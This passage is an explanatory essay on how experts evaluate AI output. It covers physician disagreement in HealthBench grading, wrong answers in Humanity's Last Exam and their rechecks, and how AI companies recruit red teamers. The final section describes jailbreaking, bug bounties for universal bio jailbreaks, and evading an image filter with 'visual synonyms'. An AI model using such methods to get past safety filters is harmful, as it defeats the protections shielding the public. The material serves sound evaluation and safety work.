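The Lahore and dermatology trials had answer keys, so the researchers could mark each doctor right or wrong. Most AI answers to patients' questions have no key, so physicians usually grade them instead, and they often disagree about the same answer. A course that teaches everyone the same standard should fix the problem if some physicians are simply stricter than others, but disagreement with other causes needs other remedies.

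Researchers can test this on data from HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so an answer can lose points for doing something harmful. OpenAI also published a large set of physicians' verdicts on whether particular answers met particular criteria.

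*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. A case here is one AI answer judged on one criterion. There are 29,511 cases but only 34 criteria, because the same criteria apply to many conversations. The physicians said "met" in 77.0% of their verdicts. Nearly all cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

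### Correcting for chance agreement

Some of the agreement on 77.5% of cases may be luck, because graders who say "met" most of the time will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore usually measure inter-rater agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from guessing. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two graders ignore the answers and say "met" at random 77% of the time. Both say "met" in 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of cases, and both say "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3%, so they agree in 64.6%. The physicians agreed in 77.5%, which gives:

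κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This is only approximate. The 22.5% counts a case as split if even one of up to five graders dissents. Among pairs of graders, 22.0% disagree, which gives a kappa of 0.38, so 0.37 is a fair middle figure. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all 34 criteria as equally easy to meet, so physicians get credit for agreeing that an easy criterion is easy. Adjusting for the differences between criteria, using the variance that Borgohain and Mariathas report, lowers kappa to roughly 0.25 to 0.3.

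Kappa can also be low when graders agree most of the time. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, asked clinicians whether errors planted in AI answers could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. For the nine most direct types of error, such as a wrong dose, pairs of clinicians agreed 84% of the time. Kappa was only 0.29, because 87% of the verdicts were "yes", and two graders who answered "yes" at random that often would agree 77% of the time. Kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

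Physicians have agreed more closely on other tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct, and their average kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on which AI model had written the answers.

### How much strictness explains

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model to find out why HealthBench verdicts vary, counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. Differences between physicians, some of whom are stricter than others, accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

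The remaining 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no separate term for the case. If one answer tells a patient to see a doctor and another doesn't, two physicians in perfect agreement will still give the two answers different verdicts.

The disagreement rate lets us roughly separate the variance within cases from the variance between them. A verdict of 0 and a verdict of 1 have a sample variance of 0.5, and two matching verdicts have a variance of 0. If 22.0% of pairs differ, the average variance within a case is 0.11, out of a total of about 0.18.

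| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter overall | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are harder to meet | 15.8% |
| Some answers meet a given criterion better than others | about 23% |
| Physicians judge the same case differently for other reasons | about 59% |

If training made every physician equally strict and changed nothing else, the share of pairs who disagree would fall from 22.0% to about 21.1%. In a cruder test, Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading, and the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

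Borgohain and Mariathas found little support for other explanations. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how much disagreement their cases produced. Physicians who graded within their own specialty disagreed about as often as those who didn't, though this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. Models that used a numerical representation of the full text to predict which cases physicians would disagree on did no better than chance.

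Some of the remaining disagreement is probably pattern noise, a term from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. One physician may be strict about drug doses and relaxed about follow-up appointments, while a colleague is the reverse. They are equally strict on average but disagree on many cases. Some of the disagreement is probably occasion noise, where the same physician would give a different verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate the two, because no physician graded the same case twice. In a study they cite, pathologists re-reading breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, only 53% of the time. Averaging several graders' verdicts reduces occasion noise, but teaching graders the right standard may not reduce it.

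### Training graders to a common standard

Graders may differ little in strictness because they have already been trained, so small differences between them don't show that training is useless. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* describes training for people who graded junior doctors on their teaching. The graders' agreement rose from 0.04 before training to 0.64 after it, on a measure where 1 is perfect. In the grading that followed, differences between raters accounted for only 2.1% of the variance.

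Training can make graders equally strict, and frame-of-reference training could in principle also reduce pattern noise. In this method, graders score sample performances, compare their scores with an agreed standard and discuss the differences, so two physicians may discover that they read the same criterion differently.

The closest evidence comes from examiners who grade students in simulated clinical examinations. In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies, most of which used such examinations, and found that training had mixed results. In one study, Weitz and colleagues found that physicians who had attended a 90-minute workshop graded more strictly than those who had not, but with no measurable difference in accuracy. An auditor can likewise flag more AI outputs without getting better at telling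 right from wrong. In another study, Watari and colleagues gave some physical therapists two 90-minute online discussions of sample videos and gave others only an explanation of the scoring sheet. The first group scored more accurately, and still did a month later, but therapists who were already accurate did not improve.

The review also includes a randomised trial by Yeates and colleagues with 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. One group spent 35 minutes watching and discussing an excellent performance and a borderline one before grading, while the control group graded without this training. The training didn't improve accuracy overall, but it improved accuracy on borderline performances and reduced the variation among the examiners whose scores were furthest from the rest. These two improvements were secondary results, so they are weaker evidence than the main one.

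In the HealthBench data, physicians mostly agreed about very good answers and split on middling ones. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an answer with nearly unanimous verdicts can't have much disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for most of this effect, an answer's quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, a course for AI auditors should probably spend its time on borderline answers, because an obviously dangerous answer teaches physicians little about the cases on which they will disagree.

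### Missing context

Changing the case may reduce disagreement more than changing the grader. Physicians had separately tagged some HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. Some had reducible uncertainty, because the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, as when a parent asks how much medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight. Others had irreducible uncertainty, because medicine has no settled answer.

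| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better case design. They are right, but the possible gain is larger than the 3% suggests. That figure means the tags are bad at predicting whether physicians will disagree on a particular case. If clearer conversations brought disagreement in the last row down to 13.2%, disagreement across all three groups would fall from about 19% to about 13%, a reduction of nearly a third. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement,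 but these conversations may also be harder in other ways. Researchers could test this by adding the missing details to half of these conversations and having physicians grade both versions.

The way a grading task is set up can also affect agreement a lot. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, had six physicians grade 300 answers to real patients' questions, both as whole answers and sentence by sentence. Without any retraining, the physicians' agreement about correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for single sentences, while their agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. These figures use a version of kappa that assumes guessers choose every verdict equally often. It would give about 0.55 for the HealthBench verdicts, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

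Auditors who check answers to real patients can't rewrite the patients' questions, but they could use a third verdict that the HealthBench graders lacked, "can't tell without knowing X". This verdict would separate disagreements about medicine from different guesses about the patient, and it would show when the AI should have asked a question before answering.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The auditor from the earlier example catches 44% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. If two such auditors make their mistakes independently and check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, they agree on about 80% of the outputs and both miss about 16 of the 50 errors. If a course taught them to give identical verdicts without changing their catch rate or false-alarm rate, they would agree on every output, but both would miss 28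 errors.

The independent pair would also raise more false alarms between them, about 180 instead of 95. But the course would have removed most of the reason to hire a second auditor, while making the agreement figures look perfect.

Physicians who agreed in the HealthBench data may still have been wrong. They agreed as often about conversations on unsettled medical questions as about conversations with no uncertainty. Their agreement may have been correct if they were grading only whether the AI had admitted the uncertainty, but they could also have shared a conventional opinion that is wrong. AI graders can also share errors. In a very small check in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician gave the same grade as two AI graders on 7 of the 12 items where the two agreed. On the 8 items where they disagreed, the clinician matched the grade used to settle the disagreement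 7 times.

Training that aims only at agreement is risky because graders can come to agree on a wrong answer. They also need cases with a known answer, so that a teacher can check whether they are agreeing on the right one.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can lead graders to make the same error, because they all look for the same things. To test how much rubrics miss, Farrow and colleagues took answers written by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and had another model plant one medical error in a copy of each. An AI grader then scored both versions against HealthBench's rubric. To check that the errors mattered, 12 clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 altered answers, with two reviewers for each.

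| Planted error | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Reviews saying the error could change diagnosis or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait when care is urgent | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 94% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 50% |
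| All 13 types | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 80% |

Reviewers said that every wrong dose could change the patient's care, but the score fell in only a fifth of these cases. The physicians who wrote the rubrics could foresee that an answer might fail to send someone to hospital, and wrote criteria for that, but they couldn't list every number an AI might get wrong. If a criterion awards points for recommending paracetamol, an answer that recommends a dangerous dose will still earn them.

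The number of criteria probably matters too. HealthBench has about 11 per conversation. HealthBench Professional, a later test built around clinicians' own questions, has about two, and the planted error left the score unchanged in 89.2% of its pairs.

The AI grader is part of the problem. When Farrow and colleagues gave a similar set of altered answers to three different AI graders, 42% to 60% of the scores stayed the same, depending on the grader. A physician using the same rubric might well notice an overdose but would have no criterion to report it under. The original answers may also have contained errors, and planted errors may differ from those models make naturally.

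Adding criteria for known types of error helps only partly. In one test, a grader given a criterion about invented evidence caught 90.6% of the planted examples but also flagged many real studies as invented, especially recent ones. For human auditors, an easy improvement would be to end every rubric with an open question about what else is wrong with the answer. Trainers could then plant errors that no criterion covers and count how many the auditors report.

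### The time a full check takes

In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to check an AI's work without a rubric. They had AI systems recommend treatment for 72 real patients. One oncologist then tried to verify every claim in ten of the recommendations, all from one of the best-performing systems.

The ten took 15 hours and 45 minutes in total. The quickest took 45 minutes and the slowest two and a half hours. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues spent about four minutes on each answer when they graded it whole, and nearly eight when they graded it sentence by sentence, but the answers they graded were much shorter and concerned everyday medical questions.

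The oncologist found 75 errors, or one for every 13 minutes of work. Fifteen were wrong or imprecise recommendations, and 12 were recommendations the AI should have made but didn't. In 17 places the recommendation was right but the reason given was wrong, and in 12 the AI cited a real source that didn't support its claim. Someone who checked only whether the treatment was acceptable would have missed many of these errors.

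At the same pace, one oncologist would need about 113 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to check a single system's recommendations for all 72 patients. Almeida and colleagues suggest that doctors might prefer to search trusted sources themselves. Because only one oncologist did the checking, we can't tell from the study how many errors that person missed or how many of the 75 a colleague would dispute. Having a colleague check just the ten recommendations would take roughly another two working days.

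## Biology and chemistry: the exam whose expert reviewers approved wrong answers

The expert reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions for testing AI models, approved a large number of wrong answers in biology and chemistry. They held graduate degrees in their fields but had about five minutes per question, while the oncologist who checked AI treatment recommendations needed at least 45 minutes for each one.

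The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released the exam in early 2025 because leading models were already scoring above 90% on older tests. Its errors are in answers that people wrote, so the exam doesn't directly test how well experts audit AI. But several groups have since rechecked the answers, which rarely happens once experts have approved something.

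### How the exam was built

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes an exam written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They gave each question a short answer that software could mark, and explained the answer in writing. The exam's organisers banned open-ended questions, questions that a web search could easily answer, and anything related to weapons of mass destruction, which AI companies test separately.

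The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper, which later appeared in *Nature*.

Questions went to human reviewers only if leading AI models failed them. For short-answer questions, every model the organisers tried, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, had to answer wrongly. For multiple-choice questions, all but one had to, since a model can guess correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Human review reduced these to 6,000 candidates. According to Scale AI, public feedback and the removal of searchable questions after the release led to the final 2,500.

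### What the reviewers checked

In the first round of review, one to three people with graduate degrees scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and reviewers they had trained approved the best questions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), includes the reviewers' instructions. Each question had to be precise and have an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and reviewers also rated how complex it was and how well it fitted its field. They were to spend three to five minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* version leaves out the time limit but confirms that reviewers concentrated on whether questions met the guidelines.

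A reviewer could therefore follow the instructions and still approve a wrong answer. One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule, a small sealed glass container of medicine, may be used after being opened in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, and the rationale cited the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, read the standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials and that an ampoule should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed.

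The question looks fine on a quick reading because it is precise, has one short answer and cites an authority. A reviewer has to open the standard to find the problem, which is that it treats two kinds of container differently. Physicians in the dermatology trial showed a similar weakness when they gave up correct answers because a cited passage on the right subject seemed to support a wrong one.

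The ban on searchable questions was meant to stop models from looking up the answers, but it also stopped reviewers from doing so, which made checking even harder. Some questions drew on contributors' own laboratory work, and the organisers acknowledge that outsiders often can't verify these from the literature, so five minutes was very little time to check them.

More checking would have been expensive but possible. If an expert charged $100 an hour, two hours on each of the final 2,500 questions would have cost $500,000, the same as the prize pool.

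### Why the estimates of the error rate differ

In July 2025 FutureHouse published an audit of the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own AI research tools, FutureHouse found that 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

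The organisers then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. They estimated 15.4% for the exam as a whole, based on a sample of 200 questions that students at leading American universities worked through in full. Organisers, question writers and students then discussed each suspected error until they reached a consensus.

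Much of the gap between 29% and 18% may come from the rule for counting an answer as disputed. The organisers calculate that their 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, although the two groups didn't examine exactly the same questions.

To see how much the rule can matter, suppose 18% of the answers are wrong, and each reviewer, working independently, flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

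| An answer counts as disputed if | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two reviewers object | 64% | 1% | 12% |
| At least two of three object | 90% | 3% | 18% |
| One reviewer, working alone, objects | 80% | 10% | 23% |
| Either of two objects | 96% | 19% | 33% |
| Any of three objects | 99% | 27% | 40% |

The answers and the reviewers' skill are the same in every row, but the measured error rate ranges from 12% to 40%. Adding reviewers raises the rate if one objection is enough to mark an answer wrong, and lowers it if every reviewer has to object. The second row matches the true rate only because missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel out. An expert-measured error rate means little without the number of reviewers and the rule for combining their verdicts.

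The organisers have a fair argument for letting reviewers discuss questions, because in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. But discussion can also remove valid objections, particularly when the question's author takes part and has a prize or co-authorship at stake. Neither estimate comes from a disinterested party, since the organisers were assessing their own exam and FutureHouse sells the idea that AI can check scientific claims.

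Some disputes were about what counts as a correct answer. One multiple-choice question asked which foods adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and the official answer was nectar. FutureHouse found records of related insects eating nectar but none of snakeflies doing so. The rationale for the official answer argued that three of the other foods were native to New Zealand, where snakeflies don't live. Nectar may well be the most plausible choice on the list, which the organisers say is all some questions asked for, but the word "recorded", taken literally, requires a documented case.

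### How the filter concentrates errors

FutureHouse blamed the reward for stumping models. The effect is partly arithmetic, and it would occur even if every contributor were honest and careful.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong official answers. The models can solve 80% of the other 950, so the filter removes those 760 and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 flawed questions, because a model that gives the right answer doesn't match the official one and is marked wrong. About 240 questions remain, and about 50 of them (21%) have wrong official answers.

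In general, if a share *e* of the submitted answers is wrong and the models solve a share *s* of the sound questions, the share of surviving questions with wrong answers is:

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

This assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the contributor. They sometimes will, since both may have learned the same misconception, and the filter will then remove the flawed question. With 5% of submitted answers wrong, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

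| Sound questions the models can solve | Surviving questions with wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

A filter that worked tolerably with weak models can therefore produce a test made up mostly of mistakes when the models are strong. Anyone using this method with late-2026 models will need much more careful reviewers than the organisers needed in 2024.

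The exam's numbers fit this explanation. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of those reached reviewers, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that did. This is only a rough check, because many of the attempts were revised versions of earlier ones.

Those revisions probably made the problem worse. When several strong models give a different answer from the contributor's, contributors have good reason to recheck their own. Under the exam's rules, that disagreement also qualified the question for review and perhaps for $5,000. Contributors could keep adjusting a question until the models failed, without knowing whether it had become harder or merely ambiguous.

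The reviewers also needed to know what the filter had done. In the example, the odds that an official answer is correct are 19 to 1 before the filter and 3.8 to 1 after it. By signal detection theory, a reviewer who knows about the filter should need only a fifth as much evidence to flag an answer. Reviewers who assume that a professor's answer is nearly always right will set their threshold far too high for the filtered questions.

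### What a full recheck found

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and rationale separately, and several AI models tried each question eight times. In-house experts then decided whether to accept the question as it stood. If it was flawed but repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose or combined them.

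| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some of the revised questions had a correct answer but a faulty rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 73% is not the share of the exam's answers that were incorrect. Zhai and colleagues also required positive evidence that a question was sound before they verified it, so finding no mistake was not enough.

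The 689 uncertain questions were ones the experts couldn't agree on, or ones that could be settled only with unusual assumptions, authoritative outside references or specialist knowledge that the team lacked. Zhai and colleagues published them as a separate set, labelling each with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many questions from other fields went into this set unverified.

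The original reviewers had been told to look mainly at the form of the questions, and they missed many wrong answers in biology. Among the biology and medicine questions that weren't verified at the first stage, more than 92% were properly worded, but 38% had wrong answers and 66% had faulty rationales. If biology questions failed the first stage at the exam's average rate, about 28% of all the biology answers were wrong. That would be close to FutureHouse's estimate, but the failure rate for biology could easily have differed from the average.

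Reviewers didn't need rare expertise to spot some of these errors. One medical question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye and raises the eyelid. It located the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the nerve's control centre is in the midbrain. Other errors appeared only when somebody did the calculation. In a chemistry question, the masses given for a protein and the lipids bound to it didn't add up to the stated total, so the problem had no solution.

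The errors had made AI models look worse than they were. Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had corrected, and every model's accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. On the whole text-only exam, accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points.

This recheck has no outside measure of its accuracy either. AI models suggested some of the repairs, so a mistake that many models share could have entered the new answers and raised those models' scores. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, but the experts saw that output and may have deferred to it. Deliberately planting errors would have shown how often the checkers missed them.

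### A review process that required correct answers

OpenAI used a more demanding process for a later science test, described in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Former medallists and national coaches from international science olympiads wrote short-answer problems for one part of the test. Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote research problems for the other part, meant to take at least three to five hours to solve.

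Independent experts read every question, answer and explanation, and had to verify that the question was correct and followed the guidelines. Each olympiad problem had at least one such review. Each research problem had at least two, because research problems have open-ended answers and rubrics that are harder to get right. If a writer and a reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or discard the question. Other experts then reviewed the whole collection. OpenAI started with more than 500 olympiad problems and 200 research problems, published 100 of the olympiad problems and 60 of the research problems, and kept the rest private.

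This should leave fewer errors. In the earlier example, 240 questions remained after the filter, and 50 of them had wrong answers. If a reviewer catches 80% of wrong answers, has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and discards everything suspicious, 10 wrong answers remain among 181 questions, or 5.5%. If two such reviewers work independently and either can veto a question, 2 wrong answers remain among about 156, or 1.3%. The two reviewers also discard 36 of the 190 sound questions, which is acceptable when writers can supply more.

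Wang and colleagues also discarded or changed FrontierScience questions that OpenAI's models got right, so the benchmark has the same tendency to concentrate errors. They describe the steps of the review, but not the time spent on each question or the number of errors caught. The process is clearly better designed than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, but measuring FrontierScience's actual error rate would require a recheck like the one by Zhai and colleagues.

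### How far this applies to auditing AI

The original reviewers and those who later found the errors had similar credentials. Zhai and colleagues mostly used experts with master's degrees and doctorates, and the organisers' own audit used students. But the later checkers had a different task. They had to establish whether an answer was correct, and the students had to solve the question in full. This extra work seems likely to have mattered more than qualifications, but nobody gave the same reviewers the same questions with and without a time limit. The later checkers also knew they were looking for errors. Nobody compared the reviewers whom the organisers had trained with untrained ones, so we can't tell from this case whether that training helped.

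The case also doesn't show what share of wrong answers the original reviewers caught. They rejected more than half of the 13,000 questions, but nobody knows how many of those had wrong answers. AI systems also make different mistakes from people. For example, a model may invent a whole standard, whereas a human contributor might misremember one point of a real one.

People auditing AI systems are prone to the same mistake of checking form instead of substance. An AI's answer usually comes with a fluent explanation, just as the exam questions came with a rationale, and an auditor with five minutes will tend to judge whether the explanation sounds right. An organisation that wants auditors to verify answers has to tell them so and pay for the time.

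The same filtering effect occurs wherever software removes the easy cases before a person sees them. If a hospital's system clears the routine reports and sends doctors only the doubtful ones, the doctors will see a much higher error rate than the system has overall. They need to know this to set a sensible threshold. Unlike test makers, they also can't discard a case because two experts disagree about it.

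As models improve, experts' own answers become a less reliable standard for judging them. In 2025 o1 scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam. If 15.4% of the official answers were wrong and o1 never matched them, those errors would explain about a sixth of its apparent failures. By August 2026 the best score listed in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* was Claude Fable 5's 55.5%. On the same assumptions, the errors would explain about a third of that model's apparent failures. For the same reason, an auditor who disagrees with a strong model needs to check the evidence for both answers before marking the model wrong.

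## Biology: how AI companies recruit experts for red teaming

Humanity's Last Exam left testing on weapons of mass destruction to the AI companies, which recruit biologists, chemists and security specialists to help with it. These experts have to judge both whether a model's answer is right and whether it would help someone do harm, and there is no answer key for the second judgment.

### From 41 outside experts to permanent posts

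OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to test GPT-4 in August 2022, months before it released the model. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how OpenAI chose 41 researchers and professionals. OpenAI first picked fields, including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare, based partly on risks seen in earlier models and partly on growing interest from users. It then looked for people with research or work experience in those fields.

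The experts tried early versions of GPT-4, and later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI started with a guess about where the risks were highest, had the experts test those areas, and then adjusted. It published a summary of the results in GPT-4's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

A year later, OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers, and listed 26 fields of interest, including biology, finance and child safety. Applicants had to have demonstrated expertise and no conflicts of interest, but didn't need experience with AI. Members might work as little as five hours a year. OpenAI had them sign non-disclosure agreements, chose who worked on each project, and paid those people for it.

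Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a deeper study of a single field. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. Together they first worked out what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. The experts then learned to jailbreak the model, or get it to answer requests it would normally refuse. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that cover the public version.

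Anthropic found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed and useful answers at an expert's level, though not often in most of the areas studied. It thought the effect on a bad actor's abilities was probably small but growing fast. Anthropic changed its training process to reduce harmful outputs and added filters to its public model that make it harder to collect many pieces of expert-level information.

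Anthropic estimates that this kind of testing takes subject specialists and AI specialists more than 100 hours in total. Twenty members of OpenAI's network could supply 100 hours at five hours each, but each would spend some of that time getting used to the model. Anthropic's experts had lessons and more practice, which seems better. But Anthropic didn't compare them with experts who had no lessons, so the project can't show how much the lessons helped.

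By 2025 Anthropic also had small in-house teams for biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI autonomy. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), a recruitment post, describes the job of building evaluations as ideal for generalist engineers, who would work with the company's own domain leads and with outside experts. Engineers can then build the software that runs the tests and rely on biologists to decide which biological questions matter.

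OpenAI has started paying outsiders who get past its models' safeguards. *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that would get a model to answer all ten of its questions on biological and chemical safety. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and required that the prompt not trigger moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI invites some red teamers and vets applications from others, who submit their name, affiliation and experience.

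Participants in OpenAI's bounty need to know less biology than the experts of 2022 did, because OpenAI has already decided which questions are dangerous and participants only have to get them answered. The bounty therefore tests the safeguards, and someone else has to judge the biology.

OpenAI now makes an employee responsible for the final review of biological risk before the company pays an award, according to *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, its 2026 advertisement for the job. The job calls for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and pays $158,400 to $320,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist Cyber* advertises a similar job in cybersecurity.

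### How companies use what the experts find

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that what experts can learn depends heavily on which version of a model they test. Testing a version without safeguards can show early what the model is capable of, but that version may be awkward to use and unlike the eventual product. Testing the released product shows how its actual safeguards perform, but by then the public also has access to it.

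OpenAI tells red teamers what the model can do, which safeguards it has (where appropriate), which risks to concentrate on and how to record their findings. It keeps its instructions open-ended when looking for unknown risks, but may specify the areas to test and the reporting format when it has a particular threat in mind.

A typical record contains the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem, a risk rating and notes on how the expert arrived at the rating. The notes could help train new red teamers, much as experienced neonatal nurses' accounts of their cases became a course for new nurses. Ahmad and colleagues don't describe using the notes for this.

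OpenAI staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they consider writing one or changing how the model should behave. They also turn some of the experts' prompts into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, red teamers found gaps in the protections against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the red teamers' prompts, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the bad ones.

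An automated test based on experts' ratings lets a company reuse a few hours of their work on every later model, but it also repeats their mistakes. If the experts rated a dangerous kind of answer as harmless, the test will probably let it through each time.

### What a misuse tester needs to be able to do

OpenAI's advertisement puts subject knowledge first. Scientists helped test how well o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, could write protocols for biological experiments and handle questions about laboratory safety. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve at advanced subjects, people will need to know more to judge correctly how risky an answer is.

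A good biologist may still be a poor red teamer. The advertisement asks for an "adversarial mindset", meaning the ability to work out how a determined person would misuse a model at each stage of a project. The testers of DALL-E 2, an earlier image generator, found a weakness that direct requests alone would not have revealed. They could get round its ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones.

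The tester must also judge the risk and report it. The specialist at OpenAI has to rank unclear findings by severity, feasibility, novelty, exposure and potential impact, and distinguish legitimate research from content that could enable harm. The specialist's advice must be clear to lawyers and executives as well as scientists. OpenAI also advertises a related job, *Model Policy Manager*, which involves writing policies on where scientific inquiry ends and enabling misuse begins.

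Jailbreaking is probably the easiest of these skills to teach, since Anthropic's experts learned it during a six-month project, while OpenAI wants experts to have eight years of experience in their subject. There is much less evidence about judging risk. Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor Anthropic report how often two experts gave the same answer the same risk rating, or how often their ratings were right. Physicians grading HealthBench answers disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even with written criteria. Red teamers looking for unknown risks have less guidance, so they are unlikely to agree more often.

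### Accurate answers and harmful ones

An output auditor checks an answer against the facts, but a misuse tester has to compare what a person could do with the answer to what the same person could do without it. This difference, called uplift, depends on who is asking, what they already know, and what else they can find.

| Answer | Accuracy | Help to someone who wants to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook account of how viruses copy themselves | Correct | Almost none, since any library has it |
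| Advice that solves a practical problem at which most beginners give up | Correct | Possibly a lot |
| Long technical instructions with a mistake in an essential step | Wrong | Little, unless the reader can find and fix the mistake |
| A refusal to explain a patient's blood test | Nothing to check | None, but the patient goes without an answer |

The third answer in the table probably looks the most alarming, which is why a single output is poor evidence of danger. Anthropic points out that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Suppose a project needs ten, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and the user can't spot them, all ten will be right only 11% of the time. At 95% accuracy the chance is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. An expert who read a few answers from each of these three models might describe them all as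 fairly reliable.

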